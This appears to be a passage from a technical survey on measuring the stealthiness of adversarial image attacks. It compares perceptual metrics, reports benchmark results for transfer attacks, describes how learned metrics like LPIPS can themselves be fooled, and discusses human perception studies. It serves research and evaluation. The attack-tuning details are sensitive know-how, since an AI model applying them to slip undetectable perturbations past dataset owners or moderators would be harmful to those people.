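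ΔE catches colour changes that SSIM can miss. For example, adding 16 to red and subtracting 8 from green in a mid-grey area changes the grey value by less than 0.1, because the usual conversion to grey weights green about twice as heavily as red. SSIM on the grey image is therefore 1, but ΔE is about 12, twice as much as for the brightness shift. Over a large area, the change produces a visible pink cast.

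But ΔE compares each pixel separately, so it ignores spatial pattern. The three perturbations in the table above all score between 5 and 6. In the textured patch, half the pixels are at 78 and half at 178. Fine colour noise that the eye blurs away can have the same mean ΔE as a colour cast over the whole picture. ΔE works best as a check for colour shifts, alongside a metric that covers texture.

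Published values may also be on a different scale. At ε = 16, the mean ΔE for the attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested runs from 0.66 to 1.02. On the standard scale, changing a grey pixel from 128 to 144 gives a ΔE of 5.7, and the average change in these images is at least 10 levels, so the published figures are too low to be in standard units. They can still rank the attacks against each other, but the rule of thumb doesn't apply to them, so they don't show that the changes are barely visible.

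### LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the two images inside a neural network, usually a classifier such as AlexNet or VGG. It works in four steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers. At each position in a layer, this gives a list of numbers, one per feature.
2. Scale each list to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each feature's difference by a weight, and sum the squares.
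4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

The LPIPS distance is Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ′ₗ)‖², where Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l, ŷ and ŷ′ are the scaled lists, and wₗ holds the weights. The weights are learned from people's judgments of which of two distorted images is closer to an original. Without the weights, each term is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists, which is why some papers describe LPIPS as a cosine distance.

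LPIPS can detect changes that a single formula for brightness or contrast misses, because the early layers of a network respond to edges and textures and the later ones to larger parts. However, the score has no natural unit, so an LPIPS of 0.2 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of visibility. Scores computed with AlexNet also can't be compared with scores computed with VGG.

LPIPS may make strong transfer attacks look less stealthy than they are. It compares images using the features of an image classifier, and transfer attacks try to disturb features that classifiers share. The LPIPS distance may therefore be large even if people barely see the perturbation. SSIM and ΔE use no trained network, so they are a useful check.

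### FID

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images and can't score a single one. Researchers first used it for the output of image generators. It runs every image through Inception v3 and takes 2,048 numbers from a late layer. For each set, it computes the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, then combines them:

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)². If the originals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the adversarial images have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

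FID ignores which adversarial image belongs to which original, so it would be zero if every photograph were replaced with a different one from the same set, each used once. It responds most strongly to changes that shift all the images' features in the same direction, because shifts in different directions partly cancel out in the mean. Zhao and colleagues use this to explain the very high FIDs of generative attacks, which add much the same pattern to every image.

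A curator can use FID to check whether a delivered batch differs statistically from the usual material, but it's a poor guide to whether a person would notice a change in any one image.

### NIQE and other no-reference scores

The natural image quality evaluator (NIQE) assesses an image without comparing it to the original. It converts the image to grey and evens out local brightness and contrast, much as Zhang and colleagues' method for exposing faint noise does. In ordinary photographs, the resulting values have a characteristic bell-shaped distribution, and noise or blur changes its shape.

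NIQE summarises this shape, and the relation between neighbouring pixels, with 36 numbers for each patch of the image. It then takes the mean m and covariance S of those numbers over the patches and compares them with the mean m₀ and covariance S₀ from a collection of undistorted photographs:

NIQE = √[(m − m₀)ᵀ ((S + S₀)/2)⁻¹ (m − m₀)]

NIQE's standard patch is 96 by 96 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image has room for only four. Four patches are very few for estimating the mean and covariance of 36 numbers, so the score for a single image is noisy. An average over many images is more dependable.

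NIQE doesn't measure whether an image has been altered. A clean photograph taken in fog may score worse than an adversarial one taken in sunlight, so the evaluator has to report the originals' scores too. NIQE also doesn't account for colour, and a uniform brightness shift barely changes the score. Low sensitivity to brightness is reasonable when the observer doesn't have the original, but leaving out colour is harder to defend, since a person could easily find a green face suspicious.

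CLIP-IQA is a newer no-reference score. It uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to test whether an image fits a description such as "good photo" better than "bad photo". It can respond to colour, but it shares any weaknesses CLIP has.

### Why papers report several metrics

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report nine metrics in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* because individual metrics can disagree about adversarial images. The disagreement can be large. For example, one of the nine, LF, measures the difference between the low-frequency parts of the original and adversarial images, which it gets by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels. A one-pixel checkerboard of +16 and −16 gets a perfect LF score of zero because the changes cancel within each block. A uniform brightness shift of +16 also changes every pixel by 16, but it gets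 the worst LF score possible under that cap on pixel changes.

SSIM gives the opposite ranking. On the nearly flat patch, the shift scores 0.993 and the checkerboard 0.21. Neither metric is simply wrong, because the checkerboard's visibility depends on viewing distance and zoom.

Five of the nine metrics (LPIPS, DISTS, TOPIQ-FR, CLIP-IQA and FID) use trained networks, so they are not fully independent. A perturbation that happens to suit such networks could score well on all five. Two or three metrics of different types, chosen for the observer the stealthiness claim is about, are more informative than a long list of similar ones.

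### A scoring procedure

Image-quality metrics are best computed on the saved image. Attack code usually works with fractional pixel values, and saving rounds them to whole numbers, which erases any change of less than half a level. The rounding error has an RMS of about 0.29 levels. This hardly matters for PGD at ε = 16, but it can matter for attacks with much smaller perturbations, such as Carlini and Wagner's.

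The evaluator should save the image in a lossless format such as PNG, load it again, and compute both the metrics and the success rate on that copy. Otherwise, the stealthiness score and the success rate may come from different images.

Metrics should be computed at a fixed resolution, because shrinking an image hides noise. If each new pixel is the average of a two-by-two block, independent noise of ±16 falls to an RMS of 8, and PSNR rises by 6 dB. On the nearly flat patch, SSIM rises from 0.21 to 0.51, assuming the patch's own faint variation survives the shrinking. The same averaging completely removes a one-pixel checkerboard.

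Dai and colleagues compute every metric at 224 by 224 pixels. Zhao and colleagues prepare images at 299 by 299 for Inception v3 and 224 by 224 for the other models, so anyone repeating their comparison has to keep the two sizes separate. Metrics are best computed at the size the observer would see. If that differs from the classifier's input size, it makes sense to report the metrics at both sizes.

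A report should state the exact version of each metric. For LPIPS, this means the network and the input scale. Dai and colleagues, for example, use AlexNet and rescale pixel values to the range −1 to 1. For SSIM, it means the window, the constants and the treatment of colour. MS-SSIM is a separate metric that repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the image. It tends to give higher values than plain SSIM for fine noise because shrinking the image averages the noise away.

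The evaluator should report a low percentile, such as the score that the worst 5% of images fall below, and show several of the worst images, because a mean can hide a few obvious failures. If 95% of images look perfect and 5% have visible noise in the sky, an attacker who submits a hundred images should expect about five to be noticeable.

A "±" after the mean may not describe the spread across images. *DASH* (2026), which presents an attack that learns to combine several older ones, reports an SSIM of 95.85 ± 0.07 in one test, on a scale where 100 means identical. The 0.07 is the standard deviation of five averages, each over a separate set of 1,000 images. An average of 1,000 independent scores varies about 32 (√1000) times less than the individual scores, so the scores must have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, though five averages allow only a rough estimate. The small ± means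 that the average is stable, but it doesn't rule out some bad images.

**Every FID should use the same number of images.** Computing FID involves estimating the mean of 2,048 features, and small samples make the estimate noisy. Suppose each feature has a variance of 1, and someone draws two separate sets of clean images from the same collection. The true distance is zero, but with 1,000 images per set, the first term of the formula comes to about 2 × 2,048 / 1,000 = 4.1. With 5,000 images per set, it comes to about 0.8.

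Comparing adversarial images with their originals cancels much of this error, since both sets contain the same scenes, but some remains because the perturbation affects each image differently. FIDs computed from 1,000 and 5,000 images therefore aren't comparable. The same problem can arise within a single study if the evaluator scores only successful adversarial images, because stronger attacks then contribute more images. Scoring the same number of images from each attack avoids this.

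**Separate images for tuning.** Dai and colleagues propose ST, an addition to existing attacks that discourages pixels from changing by the full ε. For each attack, they chose the strength setting that gave the best imperceptibility metrics on the same 1,000 images they used for the final evaluation. They report average improvements of 17% on LPIPS and 14% on NIQE. With only one setting to choose and 1,000 images, the selection probably didn't inflate these figures by much, but tuning on a separate set of images would have removed the doubt with little extra work.

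### When the attack has optimised the metric

Some attacks use a perceptual metric instead of a norm, or alongside one. PerC-AL adds the total ΔE to the quantity it minimises. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does the same with LPIPS, computed with a VGG network. Its objective is λ · LPIPS + f, where f falls to zero once the classifier gives the wrong label and λ weights LPIPS against f.

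Optimising an image-quality metric is a sensible way to design an attack, but it makes that metric unsuitable for judging the result. The optimiser selects changes that fool the classifier with the smallest penalty under the metric, so it will favour any visible change that the metric underrates. A good score may therefore mean that the perturbation is hard to see, or that it is visible in a way the metric underrates.

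For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that optimises SSIM, and it left a lot of noise along the four sides of the picture. A likely cause is that fewer SSIM windows cover the pixels near the edges. If the windows are 11 by 11 and have to fit inside the image, a pixel well inside the image falls within 121 of them, but a corner pixel falls within only one. Noise at the edges therefore lowers the average SSIM very little, so the score would look good even though a person would see a noisy frame.

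They found their LPIPS version much less noticeable, and it produced large changes that somewhat resemble natural shifts in lighting. This seems plausible from their example pictures. A low LPIPS score could not have established that the changes were less noticeable, because the attack was built to achieve a low score.

Optimising a metric doesn't guarantee the best score on it, though. The learned combination in *DASH* normally optimises success together with SSIM, and the paper also tries LPIPS. Both versions succeeded on over 99% of images on average, and their quality scores were as follows:

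| Metric optimised | SSIM (of 100) | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 94.43 | 0.0139 | 41.08 |
| LPIPS | 92.34 | 0.0155 | 45.89 |

The SSIM version did better even on LPIPS. Its LPIPS and FID scores are stronger evidence than its SSIM score, because it optimised neither. But the paper's extended comparison of transfer to other models gives SSIM as the only quality score. The attack's lead over its rivals there is weak evidence of stealthiness, since most of them weren't designed to raise SSIM.

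### Fooling the metrics themselves

A learned metric is a neural network, so someone can attack it directly. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested how easy this is. They used a public dataset in which people saw an original image and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. To avoid borderline cases, they kept only the 12,227 examples on which all the participants agreed.

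For each example, they took the version that the metric placed closer to the original and perturbed it until the metric preferred the other one. A successful attack is therefore a flipped judgment. PGD could change each value by up to about 3.8 levels out of 255, and the one-step FGSM by up to 6.4. A third attack changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's output. The table shows the share of judgments that flipped, counting only examples on which the metric had originally agreed with people:

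| Metric | PGD | FGSM | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 24% | 39% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 70% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 64% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 77% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 27% | 67% |

DISTS is another learned metric, designed to tolerate small differences in texture. The successful PGD perturbations for LPIPS with AlexNet had an average RMS of just 1.3 levels.

The L2 row is a useful baseline because an L2 distance can't grow by more than the L2 size of the perturbation, so PGD can flip the ranking only when the two versions' distances were already close. Some of the flips in the other rows must also come from nearly equal distances. The gap between 24% and 78% still suggests that LPIPS reacts far more strongly to a small, well-chosen change than the size of that change would justify.

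The one-pixel results need more caution. Ghildyal and Liu considered a one-pixel change imperceptible enough, but Zhang and colleagues did not. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, which gives one pixel more influence. If people can see the changed pixel, a metric that responds to it isn't necessarily wrong. For the other attacks too, the evidence of imperceptibility is a low RMS and the researchers' own inspection.

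Resolution also affects the results. On a second dataset, PGD flipped 85% of LPIPS judgments at 64 by 64 and 73% at 256 by 256. The figures were 43% and 37% for SSIM, and 12% and 4% for DISTS.

These experiments make a metric overstate a difference, but someone reviewing a claim of stealthiness worries that the metric will understate a visible one. Ghildyal and Liu also demonstrate an attack that does this, by perturbing the less similar of two versions of an image until the metric rates it as more similar. The objective of an ordinary transfer attack doesn't include the metric, so it gives the attacker no reason to do this. The risk is greatest when the attacker optimised the metric or a closely related one.

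Switching to a related metric is only a partial remedy. Ghildyal and Liu attacked LPIPS with AlexNet by slightly warping images, kept the 2,726 attacks that succeeded and appeared invisible, and tested them on other metrics. The warped images alone flipped 6% of judgments for LPIPS with VGG and 4% for SSIM. When they added 20 rounds of PGD against the same AlexNet metric, the figures rose to 43% and 26%. An attack optimised against one version of LPIPS can therefore affect another version and, to a lesser extent, SSIM, which uses no neural network.

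Researchers have tried to build metrics that are harder to fool. E-LPIPS averages the LPIPS distance over many random transformations of the images, so a perturbation has to work on all of them. The combined attack still flipped 33% of its judgments. It flipped 13% for the AlexNet version of ST-LPIPS, which Ghildyal and Liu had designed earlier to ignore small shifts. But when PGD had direct access to ST-LPIPS, it flipped 48% of judgments on the second dataset at the larger size and 82% at the smaller one. PIM, another metric that tolerates small shifts, was among the easiest to fool with warped images, so resistance to one type of change evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to others.

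A later metric, R-LPIPS, is designed to resist adversarial perturbations. Dai and colleagues cite it, along with the attacks on LPIPS, as a reason not to rely on any single perceptual model. They still use ordinary LPIPS with AlexNet as one of their nine metrics, which is reasonable for an attack that doesn't optimise LPIPS directly. For an attack that does, the evaluator should judge stealthiness without LPIPS, by checking the images with SSIM and ΔE and showing them to people.

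## Comparing attacks that share one norm bound

Zhao and colleagues scored PGD and 23 transfer attacks at ε = 16 on five metrics. They ran one attack, RFA, in two versions, so each metric gives 24 comparisons with PGD, or 120 in all. PGD has the better score in 118 of them. These eight rows cover most of the range:

| Attack | Family | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher) | ΔE (lower) | LPIPS (lower) | FID (lower) |
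|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Baseline | 28.11 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI | Gradient stabilization | 24.85 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| DI | Input augmentation | 27.99 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| DSM | Surrogate refinement | 27.95 | 0.712 | 0.667 | 0.177 | 45.9 |
| RFA | Surrogate refinement | 24.54 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
| IAA | Surrogate refinement | 26.48 | 0.671 | 0.773 | 0.205 | 145.2 |
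| CDA | Generative modeling | 24.20 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |
| BIA | Generative modeling | 24.59 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.400 | 230.5 |

These attacks all keep each colour value within 16 levels of the original, but their LPIPS scores range from 0.175 for PGD to 0.400 for BIA, and their FID scores from 34 for PGD to 1,099 for CDA.

The exceptions are the two versions of RFA, which beat PGD only on SSIM. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same benchmark, claimed that all transfer attacks are more perceptible than PGD. The later paper changes this to "almost all", which fits the numbers better.

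Many of PGD's wins are tiny, so even "almost all" overstates the pattern. Six attacks (DI, TI, SI, Admix, SGM and DSM) stay within 0.6 dB of PGD on PSNR and within 0.012 on SSIM, ΔE and LPIPS. DI and PGD differ by only 0.001 in LPIPS, which nobody should expect to see. The benchmark also doesn't report how these scores vary across images, so a reader can't tell whether such small gaps would hold on another set of photographs. It's safer to say that some transfer attacks score about the same as PGD on four of the five metrics, and others score much worse.

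### What each family does to the picture

PGD and its closest relatives add something that looks like fine coloured noise, in which neighbouring values often move in opposite directions.

Momentum makes this noise worse than the extra change to the image would explain. NI, a momentum attack, changes the image by only about 5% more on average than IAA does (PSNR of 26.0 dB against 26.5 dB), but its LPIPS is 0.300, against 0.205 for IAA. Dai and colleagues trace the visible damage to saturation, where an attack pushes values all the way to +ε or −ε. Many saturated values close together appear as coloured speckle, with ripples along edges.

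Adding ST, which discourages saturation, lowered MI's LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 at ε = 16. The largest change was still 16 levels, so the norm did not improve. But PSNR also rose, from 26.9 to 29.5 dB, which means the average change fell from about 11.5 levels to 8.6. Some of the LPIPS gain must come from changing the picture less, and the rest may come from less speckle.

An input augmentation attack needs a change that still works on resized or shifted copies of the image, so the change can't depend entirely on exact pixel positions. Zhao and colleagues describe the resulting change as a mixture of fine and coarse patterns. The attack's scores are close to PGD's except on FID.

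Feature disruption attacks score worse than input augmentation on most metrics, with LPIPS between 0.207 and 0.314 and FID between 71 and 140. One of them, TAP, includes a term meant to keep the perturbation smooth, yet its SSIM of 0.560 is the second lowest in the benchmark. An attack's smoothness term is therefore not evidence that its images look smooth.

RFA produces smooth changes because of its surrogate. An ordinary classifier relies partly on faint, fine-grained patterns, so fine noise is enough to mislead it. RFA's surrogate was trained on adversarial images with changes of up to 8 levels, so it has learned to ignore such noise, and an attacker has to alter broader shapes and shading instead. The second version of RFA supports this explanation. Its surrogate was trained against far smaller perturbations, and its scores (27.1 dB PSNR and 0.720 SSIM) are much closer to PGD's.

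The other surrogate refinement attacks don't share this smoothness. DSM and SGM score almost the same as PGD on four metrics, while IAA's FID is over four times PGD's. A reviewer can't reliably predict what a perturbation looks like from the family name, which describes how the attacker changed the surrogate.

A generator adds nearly the same pattern to every photograph. The pattern tends to be coarser than PGD's noise and sometimes resembles parts of objects. Because it hardly adapts to the picture, it can't be kept out of a clear sky or concentrated in fur. TTP, which smooths its perturbations, has the best SSIM of the five generative attacks, at 0.678, but that is still below PGD's.

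*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes UnivIntruder, an attack that uses CLIP as a surrogate to compute a single perturbation and adds it unchanged to every image. Its PSNR should therefore be almost constant across photographs, but its visibility could still vary widely because of masking. For an attack like this, a reviewer should ask for separate scores on plain images.

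### RFA and the limits of SSIM

RFA and BIA show that the average change reveals little about the pattern. Their PSNRs differ by only 0.05 dB, and both change the image by about 15 levels on average, close to the maximum of 16. But RFA's SSIM is 0.751, the best in the benchmark, while BIA's is 0.537, the worst. RFA's LPIPS is little more than half of BIA's.

RFA and PGD are harder to compare, because RFA changes the image by about 50% more than PGD and has the second-worst PSNR and ΔE of all the attacks, yet has a better SSIM than PGD. In Zhao and colleagues' breakdown of SSIM, RFA scores 0.916 on structure and 0.893 on contrast, both much higher than any other attack. The product of these scores is 0.82, but the full SSIM is 0.751, so the luminance component must lower it by very roughly another 8%. RFA apparently makes many small regions lighter or darker, which fine noise hardly does.

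Smooth perturbations lower SSIM only slightly. If a region gradually gets lighter over 30 pixels, each 11-by-11 window contains only part of the slope, which looks much like a uniform brightness shift. People may notice the change more readily, because on an ordinary monitor a ripple that repeats every 16 pixels has about 3 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human contrast sensitivity. A smooth perturbation could therefore preserve the fine structure of a photograph and still leave visible blotches.

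The RFA row supports the claim that RFA's images keep more of the original's local structure than PGD's do, but not that RFA is harder to see. Someone who cares about colour would prefer PGD. Because SSIM and ΔE disagree, there is good reason to show both sets of images to people.

### Why FID can double when nothing else moves

DI matches PGD almost exactly on PSNR, SSIM, ΔE and LPIPS, but its FID is 66 against PGD's 34. Inception v3, which supplies FID's features, is also one of the benchmark's target models. DI's images fool it 69.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for PGD's. An image must change Inception v3's features to fool it, whether or not the change is visible.

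This seems to hold across the benchmark. Over all 25 rows, the rank correlation between success against Inception v3 and FID is about 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. For LPIPS, the correlation is only about 0.24, so it seems much less affected, even though it also relies on a classifier (AlexNet, in this benchmark).

Classifiers assign almost all of CDA's images to a single category, "harp", which helps explain its very high FID. The perturbation evidently overwhelms the differences between photographs, so the attacked images' features end up close together and far from those of the originals. The clustering raises FID through the covariance, and the distance from the originals raises it through the mean.

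The results at ε = 8 fit this account. CDA's average change halves, but its success against Inception v3 drops from 97.8% to 34.4% and its FID drops from 1,099 to 76. Halving ε divides CDA's FID by more than 14, compared with between 1.3 and 4.1 for every other attack. CDA's changes would not look fourteen times less visible to a person viewing the images, and the first table likewise doesn't show that CDA is 30 times more visible than PGD.

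### When a worse copy looks more natural

Dai and colleagues tested seven existing attacks at ε = 16, using 1,000 ImageNet images and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. One of them is OPS, a 2025 attack that takes gradients at many sampled points around the current image. Another, MDCSMI, adds adaptive step sizes to MI. Part of their results:

| Attack | PSNR (higher) | LPIPS (lower) | LF (lower) | NIQE (lower) | FID (lower) |
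|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.61 | 0.155 | 0.0164 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI | 26.92 | 0.289 | 0.0228 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| DI | 26.89 | 0.296 | 0.0263 | 10.34 | 76.4 |
| MDCSMI | 25.57 | 0.343 | 0.0266 | 23.74 | 73.3 |
| OPS | 26.18 | 0.293 | 0.0337 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

OPS scores better than PGD on NIQE (6.75 against 8.29) but worse on the study's other eight metrics, including LPIPS (0.293 against 0.155). GRA and MDCSMEF also score better than PGD on NIQE and worse on the other eight.

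The LF column, which ignores fine grain, suggests a reason. OPS has a higher PSNR than MDCSMI, so it changes the image less overall, but its LF is larger. More of its perturbation must therefore be coarse, and NIQE is much less sensitive to broad changes in shading than to fine grain. This may be why OPS's images look more like ordinary photographs even though they differ more from their originals at coarse scales.

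If that's right, both scores are correct, and they apply to different observers. A dataset's owner with the original alongside has a better chance of spotting OPS than PGD. A moderator who sees only the altered picture may be more suspicious of PGD's grain. The claim about the moderator is less certain. PGD scores better than OPS on CLIP-IQA, the study's other no-reference metric (0.552 against 0.526, where higher is better). The comparison also lacks NIQE scores for the clean photographs, so a reader can't tell how much of the 6.75 comes from the attack.

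### Whether the ranking holds elsewhere

At ε = 8, Zhao and colleagues again report PGD ahead in 118 of 120 comparisons. Both exceptions now come from the main version of RFA, which beats PGD on SSIM (0.884 against 0.866) and narrowly on FID (14.8 against 15.2). The FID result is less impressive than it looks, because RFA's surrogate was trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, which makes an attack with that cap weak.

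The cap itself also matters a great deal. On PSNR, ΔE and LPIPS, the worst attack at ε = 8 scores better than the best attack at ε = 16. For example, BIA at ε = 8 has an LPIPS of 0.161, slightly better than PGD's 0.175 at ε = 16. On SSIM, the worst attack at ε = 8 ties with the best at ε = 16, at 0.751. Only FID doesn't follow this pattern. Halving the cap improves most scores by more than any change of attack does, so norm bounds are useful, but they can't rank attacks that share the same bound.

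Dai and colleagues' results match the benchmark's on the main point. PGD scores better in 51 of its 54 comparisons with the six other existing attacks they tested, and the three exceptions are all on NIQE. The results differ for DI, whose LPIPS is almost identical to PGD's in the benchmark but nearly twice PGD's, and close to MI's, in Dai and colleagues' table.

These are probably two different attacks under one name. Zhao and colleagues ran DI's core technique alone, while common implementations of DI also include momentum. They warn that combining attacks makes images less stealthy, and DI with momentum looks like an example. A reviewer who reads that "DI" is as imperceptible as PGD should check which version the authors ran.

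The two studies report almost the same LPIPS for MI, 0.290 and 0.289, but their PSNRs differ by 2 dB. This adds to the earlier doubt about the benchmark's PSNR for MI at ε = 16.

Liu and colleagues provide a less direct check. They compare six attacks at a cap of 8 and average the results over six datasets. The benchmark leaves out three of these attacks: FGSM, a variant that starts from random noise (FFGSM), and AutoPGD, which adds momentum and adjusts its own settings. The other three are PGD, MI and the basic iterative method (BIM).

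| Attack | PSNR (higher) | SSIM (higher) | LPIPS (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 32.76 | 0.957 | 0.005 |
| PGD | 32.75 | 0.957 | 0.005 |
| AutoPGD | 31.92 | 0.953 | 0.006 |
| MI | 31.61 | 0.943 | 0.007 |
| FFGSM | 31.37 | 0.940 | 0.008 |
| FGSM | 30.42 | 0.928 | 0.011 |

The three metrics rank the six attacks in the same order, and PGD again beats MI. All six add similar noise and differ mainly in how much, so almost any sensible metric would give this order. The metrics may still disagree on RFA or OPS, whose patterns are different.

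One of the study's 24 metrics, ERGAS, ranks the attacks very differently. ERGAS is an error score from satellite imaging, where lower is better. It is about 10,000 for PGD and 5,108 for FGSM, even though FGSM's mean squared error is much larger. ERGAS divides the error by the average brightness, so a few very dark images may dominate the mean score. A metric that contradicts all the obvious ones may be measuring something they miss, but it's worth ruling out this kind of arithmetic effect first.

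Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool score much better on most of Liu and colleagues' metrics, but neither caps the norm of the perturbation, so they don't belong in a comparison at equal ε.

### Reading a table of scores

Scores should be compared down a column and within one study. For PGD at ε = 8, Liu and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.957 and an LPIPS of 0.005, while Zhao and colleagues' benchmark reports 0.866 and 0.058. PGD looks far stealthier in the first study by these two metrics, but its PSNR is lower there, at 32.8 dB compared with 33.7 dB in the benchmark. Five of Liu and colleagues' six datasets consist of small images, and the two groups may have computed the metrics differently. If an author compares a new attack's LPIPS with a PGD score from another paper, the attack could look better or worse than PGD depending on which paper the score comes from.

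Dividing each attack's score by the PGD score from the same study makes comparisons across studies more reliable. PGD's LPIPS varies by a factor of 35 across four tests, but the ratio of MI's LPIPS to PGD's varies much less. It is 1.7 in the benchmark at ε = 16, 1.8 in the benchmark at ε = 8, 1.9 in Dai and colleagues' test and about 1.4 in Liu and colleagues' test.

Averaging ranks across metrics is a tempting way to get a single winner, and it can easily mislead. Ranking the eight attacks in the first table from 1 to 8 on each metric gives:

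| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | ΔE | LPIPS | FID | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAA | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| RFA | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |

IAA and RFA have almost the same average, but IAA is mediocre on every metric, while RFA is the best on one and nearly the worst on two. Their order also depends on which metrics are included. PSNR and ΔE both compare images pixel by pixel and rank these eight attacks almost identically, so the average counts much of the same information twice. Without PSNR, the averages are 4.75 for IAA and 4.25 for RFA, which puts RFA ahead.

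Ranks also don't show the size of each gap. DI ranks one place below PGD on LPIPS with a difference of 0.001, and BIA ranks one place below CDA with a difference of 0.063.

An evaluator who needs a single number should choose the metric, or the weights for several metrics, before seeing the results and explain why it suits the observer specified in the stealthiness claim. If that observer is a dataset owner who has the original images, the evaluator might use SSIM with a separate limit on ΔE, so that a good structure score can't compensate for an obvious colour cast.

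## Testing whether people notice

RFA's images score better than PGD's on SSIM but worse on ΔE. To find out which attack people would notice first, an evaluator has to show them the images, and the result depends heavily on how the test is set up. For example, the Instagram-style filter that Liu and colleagues tested was obvious beside the original image but usually went unnoticed without it.

### Designing the study

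The wording of the question determines what the study measures. Asking "Do these two images look identical?" tests whether a change is visible, while asking "Does this image look suspicious?" tests whether the image would get past someone who has no original to compare it with. Zhao and colleagues included a user study of image quality in their benchmark and cite it as evidence that attacks under the same norm bound differ greatly in stealthiness. But quality is separate from stealthiness, because a person can find a photograph grainy without suspecting that anyone tampered with it.

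Asking people what the picture shows is even less useful. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter did this in 2018, with perturbed thumbnails of digits and everyday objects. According to *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), two thumbnails at the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original could get different answers. This is evidence against those norms. But people notice a small change in a normal-sized photograph long before they mistake a cat for something else, so the 2018 study couldn't find the point at which a change becomes visible.

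Viewing time varies widely between studies. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed each image of a pair for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between. Liu and colleagues' participants took a median of 91 seconds over 20 pairs, or about four and a half seconds per pair. Sen and colleagues' participants spent nearly a minute on each trial. The blank screen also matters, because when one image directly replaces another, any difference appears as an easily noticed flicker. A dataset's owner who flips between two open files may therefore see changes that people missed in the timed test. A sensible test matches the timing and presentation that the observer in the claim would have, and the report should state both, along with the image size and the kind of screen.

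Some of the images must be unaltered, so that the evaluator can tell whether participants notice alterations or are just suspicious of every image. These controls must also look unaltered, and such images can be hard to find. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), who set out a complete procedure for human studies in *SCOOTER*, searched ImageNet by hand for three clean photographs per category. They could use their first three candidates in only 447 of the 1,000 categories. In the others, at least one candidate had a watermark, coloured border, filter or similar fault. They rejected a popular ready-made set from a 2017 competition on adversarial images partly because it had such faults too.

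The share of controls also matters. In Liu and colleagues' side-by-side test, only 10% of the pairs were identical, so a participant who noticed this could do well by answering "different" every time. Half of the pictures that Fazlija and colleagues showed were real. Moderators see a much higher share of clean images than in either test, and may have stopped expecting anything else.

The choice of participants also matters. Liu and colleagues first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid $0.50 per questionnaire, admitted only workers with approval rates above 95%, and planted two pairs of identical images and two pairs of totally different images in each questionnaire. After 200 questionnaires, workers had labeled about half of the identical pairs and about half of the totally different pairs as different. Most had evidently clicked at random, so Liu and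 colleagues recruited computer science students instead.

Screening seems a likelier explanation for the failure than the platform or low pay. Sen and colleagues used the same platform, but they recruited "master workers", whom Amazon selects for a good record, and added four trials with a sudden, obvious change. They discarded anyone who missed even one of these, which left 42 of 68 people. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the platform, and their participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. Low pay doesn't obviously explain the failure, because $0.50 comes to nearly $20 an hour at the students' median speed, while Sen and colleagues paid about $9 an hour ($5 for about 33 minutes).

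Careless participants make an attack look stealthier than it is. Suppose attentive people flag 90% of altered images and 5% of clean ones, but 30% of the participants answer at random. The overall rates become 78% and 18.5%. A reader who sees only the 78% would conclude that 22% of altered images go unnoticed, when attentive people miss only 10%.

Fazlija and colleagues guard against this at several points. They recruit through Prolific, another online platform, without telling people the entry requirements, so nobody can lie to meet them. Participants must read five colour-blindness plates correctly, then pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The main task includes six hidden checks, such as a grossly distorted photograph or a picture with a written instruction to choose a certain answer, and anyone who fails two is excluded. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment,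 74 were included in the results. Many who failed the colour test seem to have been inattentive, not colour-blind, since they missed the option for "I don't see a digit".

Screening of this kind selects people who are good at the task. That makes a claim of stealthiness harder to establish, which is probably desirable. In one experiment, Fazlija and colleagues also tested the effect of admitting people who got only four of the six pairs right, and the average ratings hardly changed.

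### Three conditions and 23 attack settings

Liu and colleagues' study is still the best worked example because it tests the same attacks on people with three levels of knowledge. It covers 23 attack settings on six image datasets. Each questionnaire contained 20 images or image pairs, and the students returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 annotations.

| | Original alongside | Other clean images for reference | No reference |
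|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Do the two images look identical? | Benign or suspicious? | Benign or suspicious? |
| Responses | 504 | 512 | 510 |
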